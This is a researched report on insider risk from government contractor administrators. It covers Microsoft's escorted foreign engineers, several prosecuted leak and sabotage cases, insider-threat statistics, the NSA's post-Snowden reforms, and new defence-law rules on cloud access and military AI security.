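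An outside assessor might have caught the omission. Microsoft hired a company called Kratos to guide it through the original approvals and carry out annual assessments, and paid for that work itself, as the government's process requires. Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but never directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreign. A former Microsoft employee said Microsoft was paying for the outcome it wanted, an accusation Kratos "vehemently denies". Dudley and Burke (2026), in *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”*, later reported wider weaknesses in FedRAMP's reviews.

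### Microsoft's defence

Microsoft argues that escorts were one of several safeguards. It told ProPublica that its workers abroad had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems". Escorts had clearances and were trained to protect data, prevent harm and use the system's specific commands and controls. A US-based employee reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox. The company also monitored its systems and ran automated code reviews to detect vulnerabilities. Nair added that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and concluded that "because these controls are stringent, residual risk is minimal".

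The claim about direct access appears to be literally true, and it matters because an engineer who has to go through an escort can't browse a file server alone. Erickson said an escort who suspected something malicious would end the session and file an incident report. DISA made the same defence, saying that the engineers only offered "guidance and recommendations to authorized administrators". But this arrangement is a safeguard only if the escort can recognise bad advice, and many escorts could not.

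The engineers could also learn a lot just from what they saw. People involved in the work told ProPublica that engineers saw detailed information about the federal cloud that hackers could exploit. The government originally explained NIST's escort rule as a way to deny uncleared people and foreigners both "visual and electronic access" to sensitive information. A good escort might keep customers' files off the screen, but an engineer diagnosing a fault still has to know how the system is set up and what went wrong. David Mihelcic, a former chief technology officer of DISA, called any visibility into the department's network a "huge risk".

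Training probably helped prevent accidental leaks, but the Insight Global escort said it fell far short of closing the gap in technical knowledge between escorts and engineers. A short course probably could not have closed it, because the engineers specialized in the services they repaired. Erickson said only the people who worked on those services would know how to fix them.

Lockbox could have been the strongest safeguard if a qualified engineer reviewed the actual commands, but Microsoft would not explain how it worked. Microsoft's statement mentions checking that "the request" was safe. This may mean the ticket describing the job, which a malicious engineer would make sound harmless. Microsoft also did not say whether the automated code reviews covered commands that an escort pasted into a running system.

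For the imaginary script above, the audit log might show that an escort's account ran fix_servers.sh at ten past two. A more detailed log would also show that the script created a new administrator account. A person or an automatic alarm would still have to flag that entry, among thousands of ordinary ones, as unnecessary for the repair. Otherwise, the log is useful only after someone discovers the attack another way.

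The Insight Global escort told ProPublica that someone would "absolutely" catch an update that let an outsider into the network, but perhaps not before it had done damage. Erickson also acknowledged that escorts did not stop foreign developers from doing bad things, but said there would be "a recording and a witness".

A recording, or a ticket with the engineer's name on it, can deter misconduct, though less so if the engineer's own government ordered it and the engineer lives beyond the reach of American courts. Erickson also thought that an escorted engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. That may be right, but Microsoft has not published anything that would let outsiders check.

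Nair's description of the risk as "minimal" is plausible for accidents and casual snooping. For deliberate sabotage by a skilled engineer, it depends on whether Lockbox and the monitoring worked well, and there is no public evidence that they did. Erickson said he saw no reason to suspect an employee more because of their country of origin. That is a decent way to judge individuals, but the department's nationality rule exists because a hostile government can pressure loyal and honest employees.

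### The Pentagon's response

On 18 July 2025, three days after the first story, Microsoft announced that China-based engineers would no longer provide technical assistance for the Defense Department's cloud. The promise did not cover Microsoft's engineers in other places, including India and the European Union. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote the same day that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. In August his department told ProPublica that using escorted foreigners for "infrastructure support" might still be an acceptable risk, depending on their country, provided they could only view the systems.

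Two separate inquiries followed. The first was a review of cloud contracts, planned to last two weeks. Hegseth's office said in August that the review was complete and had identified "a series of possible actions", but a spokesperson would not describe them.

Hegseth announced the second inquiry in a video later that month. According to the Department of Defense's *Pentagon Halts Chinese Coders Affecting DOD Cloud Systems*, he asked department experts to investigate whether the escort programme had harmed the code in the department's cloud systems. He also required a third-party audit of the programme, at no cost to taxpayers, that would include the code Chinese nationals had submitted.

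In the same video, Hegseth said the department had sent Microsoft a formal letter of concern documenting a "breach of trust". The department has not published the letter. ProPublica noted that a letter of concern is less serious than a "cure notice", which can lead the government to end a contract if the company does not fix the problem. Hegseth conceded that Microsoft had designed the programme to comply with contracting rules, which would have made a harsher penalty difficult to justify.

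New rules in September included a requirement that escorts be "technically qualified" in the technology concerned, as Dudley (2025) reported in *Pentagon Bans Tech Vendors From Using China-Based Personnel After ProPublica Investigation*. In December, Congress passed a law banning access from China and three other countries.

### Has anyone found a compromise?

Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer stole data or planted malicious code, but the Pentagon has not said that its investigation found nothing. It did not respond to ProPublica's questions about the investigation or the third-party audit for *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* (2025). By July 2026, it said only that it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

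In March 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General announced a third inquiry, a congressionally required audit of access to DoD cloud environments by contractors in "countries of concern" (*Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments*, 2026). It does not appear to have published a report yet.

Some former officials suspect that escorting has already done harm. Coker told ProPublica that it "could be part of an explanation" for the attacks the government has suffered over the years. No public evidence connects escorting to the most obvious candidate, the 2023 theft by Chinese hackers of about 60,000 State Department emails from Microsoft's cloud. The federal board that investigated the theft blamed other security lapses at Microsoft, and its report did not mention escorts. The omission does not rule out a connection, because Coker and Sherman both sat on the board and neither remembers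 it discussing escorts.

If Insight Global's hundreds of interactions a month with engineers in China were typical of the whole period, a proper search would cover tens of thousands of sessions, and investigators would need to recover the commands from each one and work out what they did. In July 2025 Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked Hegseth for the information such a search would need. In his letter, *Chairman Cotton to Hegseth* (2025), he requested details of the services the engineers had provided, the data they had received and any security incidents. He also asked how often Microsoft had audited itself and what the Defense Department had recorded of the sessions. No answer appears to be public. If the department kept no records, its investigators would have to rely largely on Microsoft's.

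## What have other contractor administrators done, and how often does it happen?

Nobody has shown that Microsoft's escorted engineers misused their access, but US courts have established that several other contractors did, by deleting government databases, spying for a foreign state or selling hacking tools to a Russian broker. Two other men face charges of leaking classified information. Only some of these people were administrators.

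| Who | Job | Administrator? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter | Staff of a company that hosted federal data | Probably | Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026; a jury convicted Sohaib in May |
| Abraham Lemma | IT contractor at three agencies | Yes, according to a senior official | Pleaded guilty in November 2026 |
| Aurelio Perez-Lugones | Systems engineer for a contractor | Yes | Indicted in January 2026; no verdict appears to be public |
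| Peter Williams | General manager at a maker of hacking tools | Unclear | Sentenced in February 2026 to 87 months in prison |
| Ian Brinksman | Software developer for a CIA contractor | Unclear | Arrested in October 2026 |

### Deleting databases after a dismissal

Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, twin brothers, worked for a Washington company that supplied software to more than 45 federal agencies and stored data for some of them. The company ran the complaints website of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles claims of job discrimination. According to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, Muneeb asked Sohaib on 1 February 2025 for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the commission. Sohaib looked it up in the database, and somebody then used it to get into the person's email.

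A well-designed system stores only a scrambled form of each password, called a hash, from which even an administrator cannot easily recover the original. Here a database query returned a readable password. The indictment also accuses Muneeb of moving about 5,400 usernames and passwords to a computer he controlled, according to the summary in the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*.

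On 18 February the company dismissed both brothers in an online meeting after discovering that Sohaib had a felony conviction. They immediately retaliated by write-protecting databases, which stops other people from changing them, and deleting about 96 databases over several hours. Many held records of freedom-of-information requests, and some held agencies' sensitive investigative files. When it announced the arrests, the Justice Department alleged that Muneeb deleted a Homeland Security database and, about a minute later, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The company's laptops had been wiped when they were returned.

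The company could probably have prevented the deletions by disabling both brothers' accounts before the meeting began. Its decision to hire them is harder to understand, because both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to access a government computer. Muneeb was sentenced to 39 months in prison and Sohaib to 24. According to CyberScoop, they committed those crimes, which included a conspiracy to hack into the State Department, while working as contractors for federal agencies. An ordinary criminal record check should have found the convictions before the company gave the brothers access to other agencies' data.

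CyberScoop describes the brothers' access as privileged, and an ordinary user could not have deleted databases belonging to several agencies, though the Justice Department does not call them administrators. The password theft might have gone unnoticed for much longer than the deletions, which were bound to attract attention. Neither brother's sentence appears to be public. The court has a sentencing hearing in the case on 16 December 2026, and Sohaib faces up to 21 years in prison.

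### Spying for Ethiopia

Abraham Lemma, a directed insider, worked as an IT contractor at the State Department, the Justice Department and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. According to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026), he conspired with senior Ethiopian officials from 2021 until his arrest in August 2023, and much of what he sent them concerned an armed conflict in Ethiopia.

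An official with ties to a foreign intelligence service gave Lemma subjects to concentrate on. Lemma replied, "Absolutely, I have been focusing on that all this week," according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested on Espionage Charges*. He seems to have acted from conviction. Addis Standard's *Ethiopian-American Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) quotes a December 2021 message in which he told a contact that "we have to finish these people once and for all". The FBI says Lemma admitted that Ethiopian officials used his information in military operations. If so, people may have died as a result, which makes this case graver than most leaks.

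He copied text from intelligence reports, at least 85 of them in one period, and deleted the classification markings. He then put the material on CDs and DVDs or wrote it out by hand, carried it out of the building, and sent it on through encrypted messaging apps.

He also seems to have shared his login. According to CBS News' *State Dept IT contractor charged with espionage*, somebody in Ethiopia used his accounts 31 times between 12 April and 21 June 2023, including when he was not in the country. As with Microsoft's escorts, the name on the account did not show who was using it.

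The Justice Department called Lemma a help desk technician in 2023, but in 2026 John Eisenberg, the assistant attorney general for national security, said Lemma had "exploited his IT administrator access". Both may be right, since help desk staff often have some administrator rights so that they can reset passwords and fix other people's machines. A person can read reports and take notes without such rights, so the rights may have mattered most for writing to discs, if the State Department restricted that.

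The State Department discovered Lemma largely by chance, during a review prompted by another leak. In April 2023 the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had posted classified documents in an online chat group. The State Department then spent 60 days reviewing its own classified systems. By the time it found Lemma, he had been passing secrets for about two years, and he might have continued for longer without that review.

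Lemma would serve between 10 and nearly 22 years under his plea agreement, which the court still has to accept. Sentencing is due on 14 April 2027.

### Leaking to a reporter

Prosecutors accuse Aurelio Perez-Lugones of giving classified reports to a *Washington Post* journalist. The law presumes him innocent, and most of the public detail comes from an FBI agent's sworn statement, Johnson's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants* (2026).

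Perez-Lugones had worked as a government contractor since 2002. Johnson says he was a system administrator whose job gave him access to classified networks and databases, and that he searched some of them without authorisation. On 28 October 2025, according to Johnson, he opened a top-secret report about a foreign country, took a screenshot, pasted it into an unmarked Word document and printed it. The screenshot had cut off one of the four bullet points at the end of the report, and three days later the *Post* published an article that quoted the other three.

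Johnson links four more articles to him in the same way. According to the Justice Department's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention*, Perez-Lugones removed his name from the headers of documents before he left work. The FBI stopped him on 8 January 2026 and found a classified report in a lunch box in his car. That day, he had told the reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone started asking questions.

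ClearanceJobs reports that his employer detected the activity, which led to the FBI's involvement, and credits the company's insider threat programme. The credit is fair, and the company did better than the NSA, which failed to notice Edward Snowden. But four of the five articles had already appeared by the time of the arrest. At least three of them quoted reports directly, which would have helped anyone checking who had printed which reports.

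In Johnson's account, Perez-Lugones allegedly searched, took screenshots and printed, much as an analyst might, and none of this required an administrator's special commands. His job may have mattered mainly because it gave him access to the network and a reason to look around.

### Stealing from the contractor's own network

Peter Williams was general manager of Trenchant, a subsidiary of the defence firm L3Harris that develops hacking tools. Between April 2022 and August 2025 he stole at least eight components of the company's *exploits*, programs that use a flaw in a device's software to break into it. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the company meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies.

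Williams sold them to a Russian broker whose clients include the Russian government. The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he received $1.3 million, and included further payments for technical support. He kept dealing with the broker after the FBI had interviewed him about the thefts. Bloomberg Government's *Hacking Firm Boss Pleads Guilty to Stealing, Selling Secrets* (2025) valued the stolen trade secrets at $35 million.

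The Justice Department mentions only Williams's "access to the defense contractor's secure network", so it is unclear whether he had administrator rights. As a general manager, he might well have had broad access without doing any technical work. His case is still important because an agency can monitor its own computers but usually has to rely on a supplier to monitor the network on which the supplier builds its products. Williams was one of the people in charge at the contractor, and his thefts went on for more than three years.

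### A leak that needed no special rights

On 23 October 2026, after a referral from the CIA, the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a developer who worked on connecting software systems for a CIA contractor. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026), he passed secrets to a romantic partner who runs an online publication and had written on social media that "I also accept leaks".

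The charges are unproven. Eisenberg said Brinksman had "reached far outside his own duties" to get the material, but did not say that Brinksman had used administrator rights. He may not have needed them, just as Snowden did not for most of his files. Taking administrator rights away from contractors would not prevent leaks that don't require them, so an agency would have to limit what each user can open.

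### What the studies counted

These cases show what is possible, but five cases that made the news cannot show how often it happens. Calculating a rate would require the number of contractor administrators who seriously misused their access in a given year and the total number of contractor administrators that year, and neither figure appears to be public.

The best-known research on insider sabotage is *Insider Threat Study: Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2005), by the US Secret Service and CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers collected 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider had set out to harm an organisation, its data or its staff. The organisations belonged to sectors such as banking, telecommunications and government. For each incident, the researchers worked through case records and interviewed people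 who knew about it. They found that:

- 86 percent of the insiders held technical jobs, and 38 percent were system administrators
- 90 percent received administrator or other privileged access when they were hired
- only 43 percent still had authorised access at the time of the attack
- 59 percent were former employees or contractors

Most of the attackers had a grievance about work, and dismissal was the most common trigger. The Akhter case, more than twenty years later, fits this pattern closely. The third figure is probably the most useful to an employer, because it means most of the attackers got in using access they should no longer have had.

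But the study provides very little evidence of how dangerous administrators are in general, because the researchers started with people who had committed sabotage and asked what jobs they held. Someone deciding whether to trust an administrator needs to know what share of administrators commit sabotage. The 38 percent comes to about 19 people over seven years, and dividing 19 by the number of American administrators would not give a meaningful rate, because the researchers did not try to find every case in the country.

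CERT later looked at contractors separately, in *Spotlight On: Insider Threat from Trusted Business Partners* (2010). A "trusted business partner" is an outside company or person that an organisation has hired and given access to its systems. CERT distinguished contractors who work alongside an organisation's own staff, as Snowden and Lemma did, from companies that do the work under their own managers, as the Akhters' employer did. But CERT drew on its collection of known cases, so this work cannot show how often such cases occur either.

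DCSA counted 815 security violations in fiscal year 2025, or about one for every fifteen cleared facilities. This is the closest thing to a recent official count of deliberate misuse by contractor administrators, but it also includes every other kind of violation and leaves out companies that handle only unclassified data.

### The people nobody caught

A more basic problem with all these sources is that they include only people who were caught. In the cases above, the Akhters destroyed things that their customers would miss, and Perez-Lugones and Brinksman allegedly gave secrets to people who published them. Each of these acts was likely to start an investigation, so the sources may leave out people whose acts were harder to notice.

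Counts of sabotage are probably more complete than counts of theft, because an administrator who copies files and sells them to a discreet buyer leaves the originals in place and gives nobody a reason to look. Lemma and Williams are the best evidence, since both copied quietly and went years without being caught. Known cases cannot show how many others have gone longer.

The number of prosecutions also depends on how hard the government looks and whom it chooses to charge. A rise in leak cases in 2026 could mean that more contractors are leaking, that monitoring has improved, or that prosecutors now give leaks a higher priority.

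### Are contractors riskier than employees?

Government employees have done the same things. Joshua Schulte was a CIA software engineer whose managers took away some of his administrator rights in 2016, after he quarreled with a colleague. Prosecutors said he secretly restored his access, copied backups containing much of the agency's collection of hacking tools, and deleted logs to hide this. WikiLeaks began publishing the material in March 2017. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison, partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse. Schulte used an administrator's powers much more directly than Lemma or Perez-Lugones seems to have.

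Nathan Laatsch was an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency division that looks for insider threats. *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that he was allegedly unhappy with the Trump administration and willing to share sensitive data with a foreign country. *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty* (JNS) reports that he copied intelligence at work and gave it to an undercover FBI agent who he thought represented that country. The FBI arrested him on 29 May 2025 after he left material at an agreed spot, according to *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government* (Cullum, 2026). He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and could receive a life sentence in January 2027 (Belmore, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case*). Teixeira, whose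 leak led to Lemma's discovery, also worked in IT, as a serviceman.

A fair comparison again requires the size of each group. In the 2005 sabotage study, roughly a tenth of the insiders were contractors, consultants or subcontractors, but the study did not measure what share of the technical staff at those organisations they made up. If that share was also a tenth, they were no riskier than anyone else, and if it was a twentieth, they were about twice as risky. Among people with the highest clearances, an older count found almost as many contractors as government employees, so similar numbers of cases from each group would be unsurprising.

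Brinksman's career shows why comparing contractors with employees may not be very informative. According to the complaint, he joined a government agency as an employee in 2020 and began working for one of its contractors in 2022. He held a top-secret clearance throughout the period the complaint covers. If the charges are true, he would count as a contractor, but he might have done the same thing as an employee.

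There are better reasons to think that the contracting arrangement, rather than the person, adds risk. Contractors move between companies and agencies, and warnings about them do not always follow, as when the NSA missed the CIA's concerns about Snowden. A company may decide whether to dismiss someone while the data at risk belongs to several agencies, as in the Akhter case. A company may also hire someone an agency would have turned down.

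Some differences between contractors and employees reduce the risk. An agency can usually remove a contractor faster than a civil servant, and a company that could lose its contract has a strong reason to monitor its staff, as Perez-Lugones's employer apparently did. On present evidence, contractors are not clearly more likely than employees to betray an agency, but the agency may find it harder to learn about a contractor's past and to cut off access in time.

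### Small risks and many administrators

Even if almost every administrator is honest, a large enough group can pose a substantial risk. To illustrate with invented numbers, not estimates, suppose that an agency depends on 1,000 administrators and that each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing their access in a given year.

The chance that a particular administrator commits no serious misuse in a year is 0.9999. The chance that all 1,000 commit none is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.905, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance of at least one serious misuse. Over ten years, that chance rises to about 63 percent.

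The answer depends heavily on the individual risk, which nobody knows:

| Yearly chance for each of 1,000 administrators | At least one serious misuse in one year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 9.5% |

An agency can lower the total risk by choosing people more carefully or by giving fewer people access. Halving either each person's risk or the number of administrators would bring the middle row down to about 5 percent in one year and 39 percent in ten. A reduction in the number of administrators is easier to check, because an agency can count accounts but cannot measure anyone's chance of turning against it.

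The risks posed by different administrators are partly linked. A foreign intelligence service might recruit several people at the same company, or a company's careless hiring might affect a whole team. For the same average risk, this clustering raises the chance of a year without any incident, but it also raises the chance that several insiders will act at once, which could defeat a safeguard that relies on one administrator to check another.

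The expected number of serious misuses also depends on how many people have access. At Customs and Border Protection, 76,000 users could reach a highly privileged account. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously misusing it in a given year, there would be seven or eight serious misuses a year. Most of those users probably didn't know they could reach the account, so the real risk was presumably much lower.

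## Did the rules adopted after these cases work?

The rules have worked only partly, as far as outsiders can tell. Three years after Edward Snowden's leaks, auditors found that the NSA had declared several reforms complete when they were not. After ProPublica exposed Microsoft's digital escorts, the Defense Department and Congress barred engineers in China from the department's systems, but nobody has published a check on whether cloud companies follow the new rules. Congress has also ordered security rules for military AI, but these may take years to reach contractors.

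### The NSA's forty reforms

In June 2013, the month the first Snowden stories appeared, the NSA began a programme called Secure-the-Net. It came to include 40 initiatives to tighten control of computers and data and watch staff more closely. That August, NSA director Keith Alexander said the agency would cut its system administrators by about 90 percent. The deadline for the whole programme was June 2015. That month, the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had finished 34 of the 40 initiatives.

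Congress ordered the Department of Defense Inspector General to find out whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses Snowden exploited. The auditors worked from January to July 2016 and examined seven initiatives that dealt with privileged access. They visited the NSA's Maryland headquarters, its centres in Texas and Utah, and a laboratory at North Carolina State University. They did not visit Hawaii, where Snowden worked. The auditors did not choose the sites at random, so their findings may not hold for the rest of the agency.

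| What the NSA set out to do | Verdict in August 2016 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|---|
| Design a new model for system administration | Done | Tiers of administrators, with access limited by task |
| Count administrators and remove rights from people who did not need them | Done | Some users lost privileged access |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done | Unlocked server racks at three of the four sites, and no guidance on managing keys |
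| Add a second stage to administrators' logins | Partly done | No such protection for some high-risk administrators |
| Monitor privileged users with technology | Not done effectively | Incomplete coverage of privileged users |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively | A steady rise in the number |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | Not done effectively | A rise over the following year |

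### How the numbers went up

After the leaks, the NSA set out to cut its number of privileged users, but it had not known beforehand how many it had. Officials had tracked them on a spreadsheet that they could no longer produce. The agency still recorded the reduction as complete in July 2013, about a month after the programme began.

The NSA's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that the agency had arbitrarily removed access from a number of users and made them email a justification to get it back. This gave the agency its first usable count of privileged users. The auditors said it should then have started reducing that number, but it reported the count as a reduction. The number rose from then until at least May 2016.

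The result was similar for data transfer agents, the people authorised to move files on removable media. The NSA's list of these agents had become corrupted in the months before the leaks, and in January 2014 the agency made them all reapply. Fewer people reapplied than officials guessed had been on the old list, and the NSA counted the difference as a reduction. The number of approved agents grew over the next 12 months.

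FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported that the NSA had culled its administrators. That is compatible with the audit if some people lost their rights while the total rose. Some of the increase may reflect better registration of people who already had access. The counts are redacted, so the public cannot tell how close the NSA came to Alexander's target of a 90 percent cut, and "privileged users" may be a wider group than the administrators he had in mind.

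The two-person rule in the audit covered entry to data centres and machine rooms, whereas the House Intelligence Committee wanted a second person involved in transfers to removable media. Snowden copied his files at a workstation, so locked racks and a second person in the machine room would not have hindered him much. These measures would do more against an administrator who wanted to remove a disk or damage a server.

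### The NSA's reply

The NSA called its progress "a good news story". It said it had reacted quickly because the danger was urgent, and that no set of measures could eliminate insider threats. The auditors accepted both points but did not change their findings.

Urgency may excuse gaps in the NSA's response in the summer of 2013, but it is a poor excuse for those that remained over the next three years. The NSA did not assess the risks to its systems until April 2016, and staff wrote the reports on some initiatives only after the agency had declared those initiatives complete. The agency agreed with all the auditors' recommendations, but its plans still left some system and network administrators without two-stage logins and some privileged users without automated monitoring.

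The Inspector General described the audit as "the first in a series" in a notice quoted in emptywheel's *A whole lot of inspector general scrutiny on intelligence community networks* (2016). Little from any later audits is public. In 2018 the NSA's own inspector general reported that data centres and equipment rooms still lacked proper two-person controls.

The reforms did not stop Harold Martin, a Booz Allen contractor who had been taking classified material home since the 1990s. He had worked at the NSA while it was carrying out the reforms, and some of what he took dated from 2014. The FBI arrested him on 27 August 2016, two days before the date on the audit report. One case cannot show that the reforms failed overall, since nobody knows how many thefts they prevented.

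### New terms for escorts

The Defense Department revised its Security Requirements Guide for cloud companies in September 2025, two months after the first story about escorts. ProPublica reported these terms:

- Only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud.
- An escort must be technically qualified in the code, system or technology involved.
- Audit logs must identify both the escort and the person escorted, including country of origin, and give details of the commands executed and the settings changed.

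The logging rule is an improvement because the log must now name the engineer as well as the escort. If a script like "fix_servers.sh" secretly created an administrator account, a proper record would connect the account to the person who supplied the script. But someone still has to notice the entry. The cloud company also keeps the log, so investigators would depend on the company whose staff they were investigating.

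The rule on qualifications addresses the main weakness of the old arrangement, but it is much harder to enforce. An escort might have a general certificate in cloud administration and still be unable to follow a repair to a particular database service. Microsoft used escorts because American specialists were expensive, but an escort who can properly judge a specialist's work could probably do much of it. A company that took the rule seriously might pay for the same expertise twice, which would be a good reason to drop escorts and hire American specialists.

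Microsoft said it was committed to implementing the requirements and had recently changed how it supports the department. It did not say how it would make sure escorts were qualified.

### Citizenship or location?

Congress then wrote a ban into law. Section 1692 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly defence policy law, bars certain people linked to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea from the Defense Department's cloud. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025.

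Summaries disagree about whom the section covers. GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA*, written for government contractors, describes a ban on *citizens* of foreign countries of concern. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people "physically located" in certain nations, and ProPublica also wrote that it covers anyone "based in" them. The two readings give different answers for some engineers:

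| Engineer | If the ban turns on citizenship | If the ban turns on location |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen in Shanghai | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese citizen in Seattle | Barred | Not barred |
| Indian citizen in Shanghai | Not barred | Barred |
| Indian citizen in Hyderabad | Not barred | Not barred |

The section seems more likely to restrict people by location than by citizenship. Representative Elise Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025) had proposed a ban on citizens of countries of concern, and GovWin's list of forbidden activities closely resembles the one in her amendment. Her heading referred to people "who are not citizens of the United States or allied countries", while the heading GovWin gives for the final section mentions only "certain individuals". BSA (2025), a software industry group, also wrote that Congress had narrowed the section and defined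 its terms more clearly than earlier drafts had. Still, GovWin was describing the final bill, so its reading may be correct. A company with Chinese citizens on its American staff would have to go by the statute's own definitions.

A rule based on location addresses the worry that China's security services can walk into an engineer's office, but it doesn't cover an engineer in Seattle whose parents live in Shanghai. A rule based on citizenship covers that engineer, but it also excludes many people who have done nothing wrong, including permanent residents whom the department's own rules allow at Levels 4 and 5. It would also miss people of other nationalities who work in China and are pressured by Chinese officials there.

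On either reading, an escort probably does not make a barred engineer's access permissible. Stefanik's amendment applied "regardless of whether the individual is supervised" by an American. It also defined indirect access to include learning about a system's configuration, network design or security controls. Escorted engineers could see such information without logging in. According to GovWin, the final section also covers indirect access and the receipt of information.

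Stefanik also wanted the defence secretary to review every cloud contract and report how many citizens of countries of concern had worked on government systems. It is unclear whether that requirement survived. The count would have given the public its first official figure for the scale of the practice.

### What companies may still do

A cloud company may still use escorted engineers in other countries, because the September 2025 guide includes rules for supervising foreign workers from non-adversarial countries. An engineer in India or the European Union can therefore supply commands for an American escort to run. The written rules are looser than Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's promise to keep out engineers from every foreign country.

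It is unclear how the stricter background checks in the guide's June 2026 edition apply to an engineer who works only through an escort.

Section 1692 also protects only the Defense Department's cloud. Microsoft had a similar arrangement for civilian departments, and the only public evidence of changes there is the company's statement that it was making them.

The ban made permanent a change that Microsoft had already announced. The ban's main effects are to bind the other cloud companies and to prevent a later defence secretary from quietly relaxing the rule. The Inspector General's pending audit of access from countries of concern may show whether companies have complied.

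### Security rules for military AI

The same defence act includes two sections on AI security. Section 1512 required a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity and governance by June 2026, according to *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, an article in Briefing Papers, a legal publication on government contracts. The policy must protect AI systems throughout their working lives, including against threats specific to AI. The department also had to review its existing practices and report to Congress by 31 August 2026.

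*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) bears more directly on contractors. In it, the U.S. Congress ordered the defence secretary to develop a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires. The framework must address tampering, theft, poisoned training data and continuous monitoring. It explicitly covers model weights, source code, training data, and the software used to test whether a model is trustworthy. The definition does not name system prompts, but it includes "all associated components" of a system, which probably covers them.

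The passage on insiders covers risk "posed to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense", including insider threats. An engineer employed by an AI company may not be part of that workforce. A separate passage orders security requirements for contractors, but its stated purpose is to counter highly capable "cyber threat actors", which suggests foreign hackers more than a company's own staff.

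Both of those passages could leave out a contractor administrator. The section lets the department fix this by requiring contractors to follow the whole framework, including whatever it contains about insiders, but officials would have to decide to do so.

Congress told the defence secretary to apply the framework to companies through their contracts, by amending the department's purchasing regulations or taking similar action. Any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts military AI would have to follow the framework's practices. The strictest rules should give the most capable systems protection similar to that of national security systems. The secretary must also tailor the rules narrowly and weigh their benefits against how much they would slow AI development.

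The section may be harder to apply to subcontractors, because it defines a covered company as one that has an agreement with the department itself. Dell was a subcontractor when Snowden worked for it at the NSA, and Microsoft hired its escorts through staffing firms. A prime contractor can pass its obligations down to subcontractors through contract clauses, but Briefing Papers notes that section 1824 of the same act limits such clauses in contracts for commercial products and services.

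### Slow deadlines and fast ones

Section 1513 sets no date for finishing the framework or changing the contracts. It required only a progress update to Congress within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline or those in section 1512, since the update and the review go to congressional committees, which need not publish them. Briefing Papers estimates that new purchasing regulations can take two to four years or longer, so AI contracts might not contain the requirements until 2028 or later.

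Congress can move faster when a rule concerns a product's origin. Section 1532 gave the department 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to remove AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek from its systems and to bar contractors from using it on the department's contracts. Searching a network for a named product is much quicker than finding out whether somebody has tampered with an approved one.

The department has been even slower to monitor its own users. Section 1623 makes permanent an insider threat programme that Congress ordered in the defence act for fiscal 2012, before Snowden began his mass downloading. The programme must detect unauthorised access to classified and controlled unclassified information. According to Briefing Papers, the explanatory statement accompanying the 2026 act sets October 2027 for a first working version and October 2028 for a complete one. The department also had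 to give Congress a plan by June 2026 for monitoring more user activity on unclassified networks, where Microsoft's escorts worked.

The next defence act could change any of this. The House Armed Services Committee sent its bill, the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), to the full House on 15 June 2026, and the Senate Armed Services Committee reported its own version the same day. Eight of the last ten defence acts became law in December. According to Briefing Papers, the new act might reconcile the many separate restrictions on China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That could include their conflicting tests of citizenship, location and origin.

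### The cloud that reviewers could not assess

New requirements are of little use if reviewers approve a system without knowing whether it meets them. Dudley and Burke found that FedRAMP, which assesses cloud services for federal agencies, had approved Microsoft's GCC High in this way. GCC High is a version of Microsoft's government cloud for more sensitive data.

FedRAMP's reviewers spent years asking Microsoft to explain how it protected information as it moved between servers, but never got a full explanation. In late 2024 an internal report said a "lack of proper detailed security documentation" left them without confidence in the system's overall security. FedRAMP authorised the system anyway. Tony Sager, a computer scientist at the NSA for more than three decades, told ProPublica that the process was "security theater".

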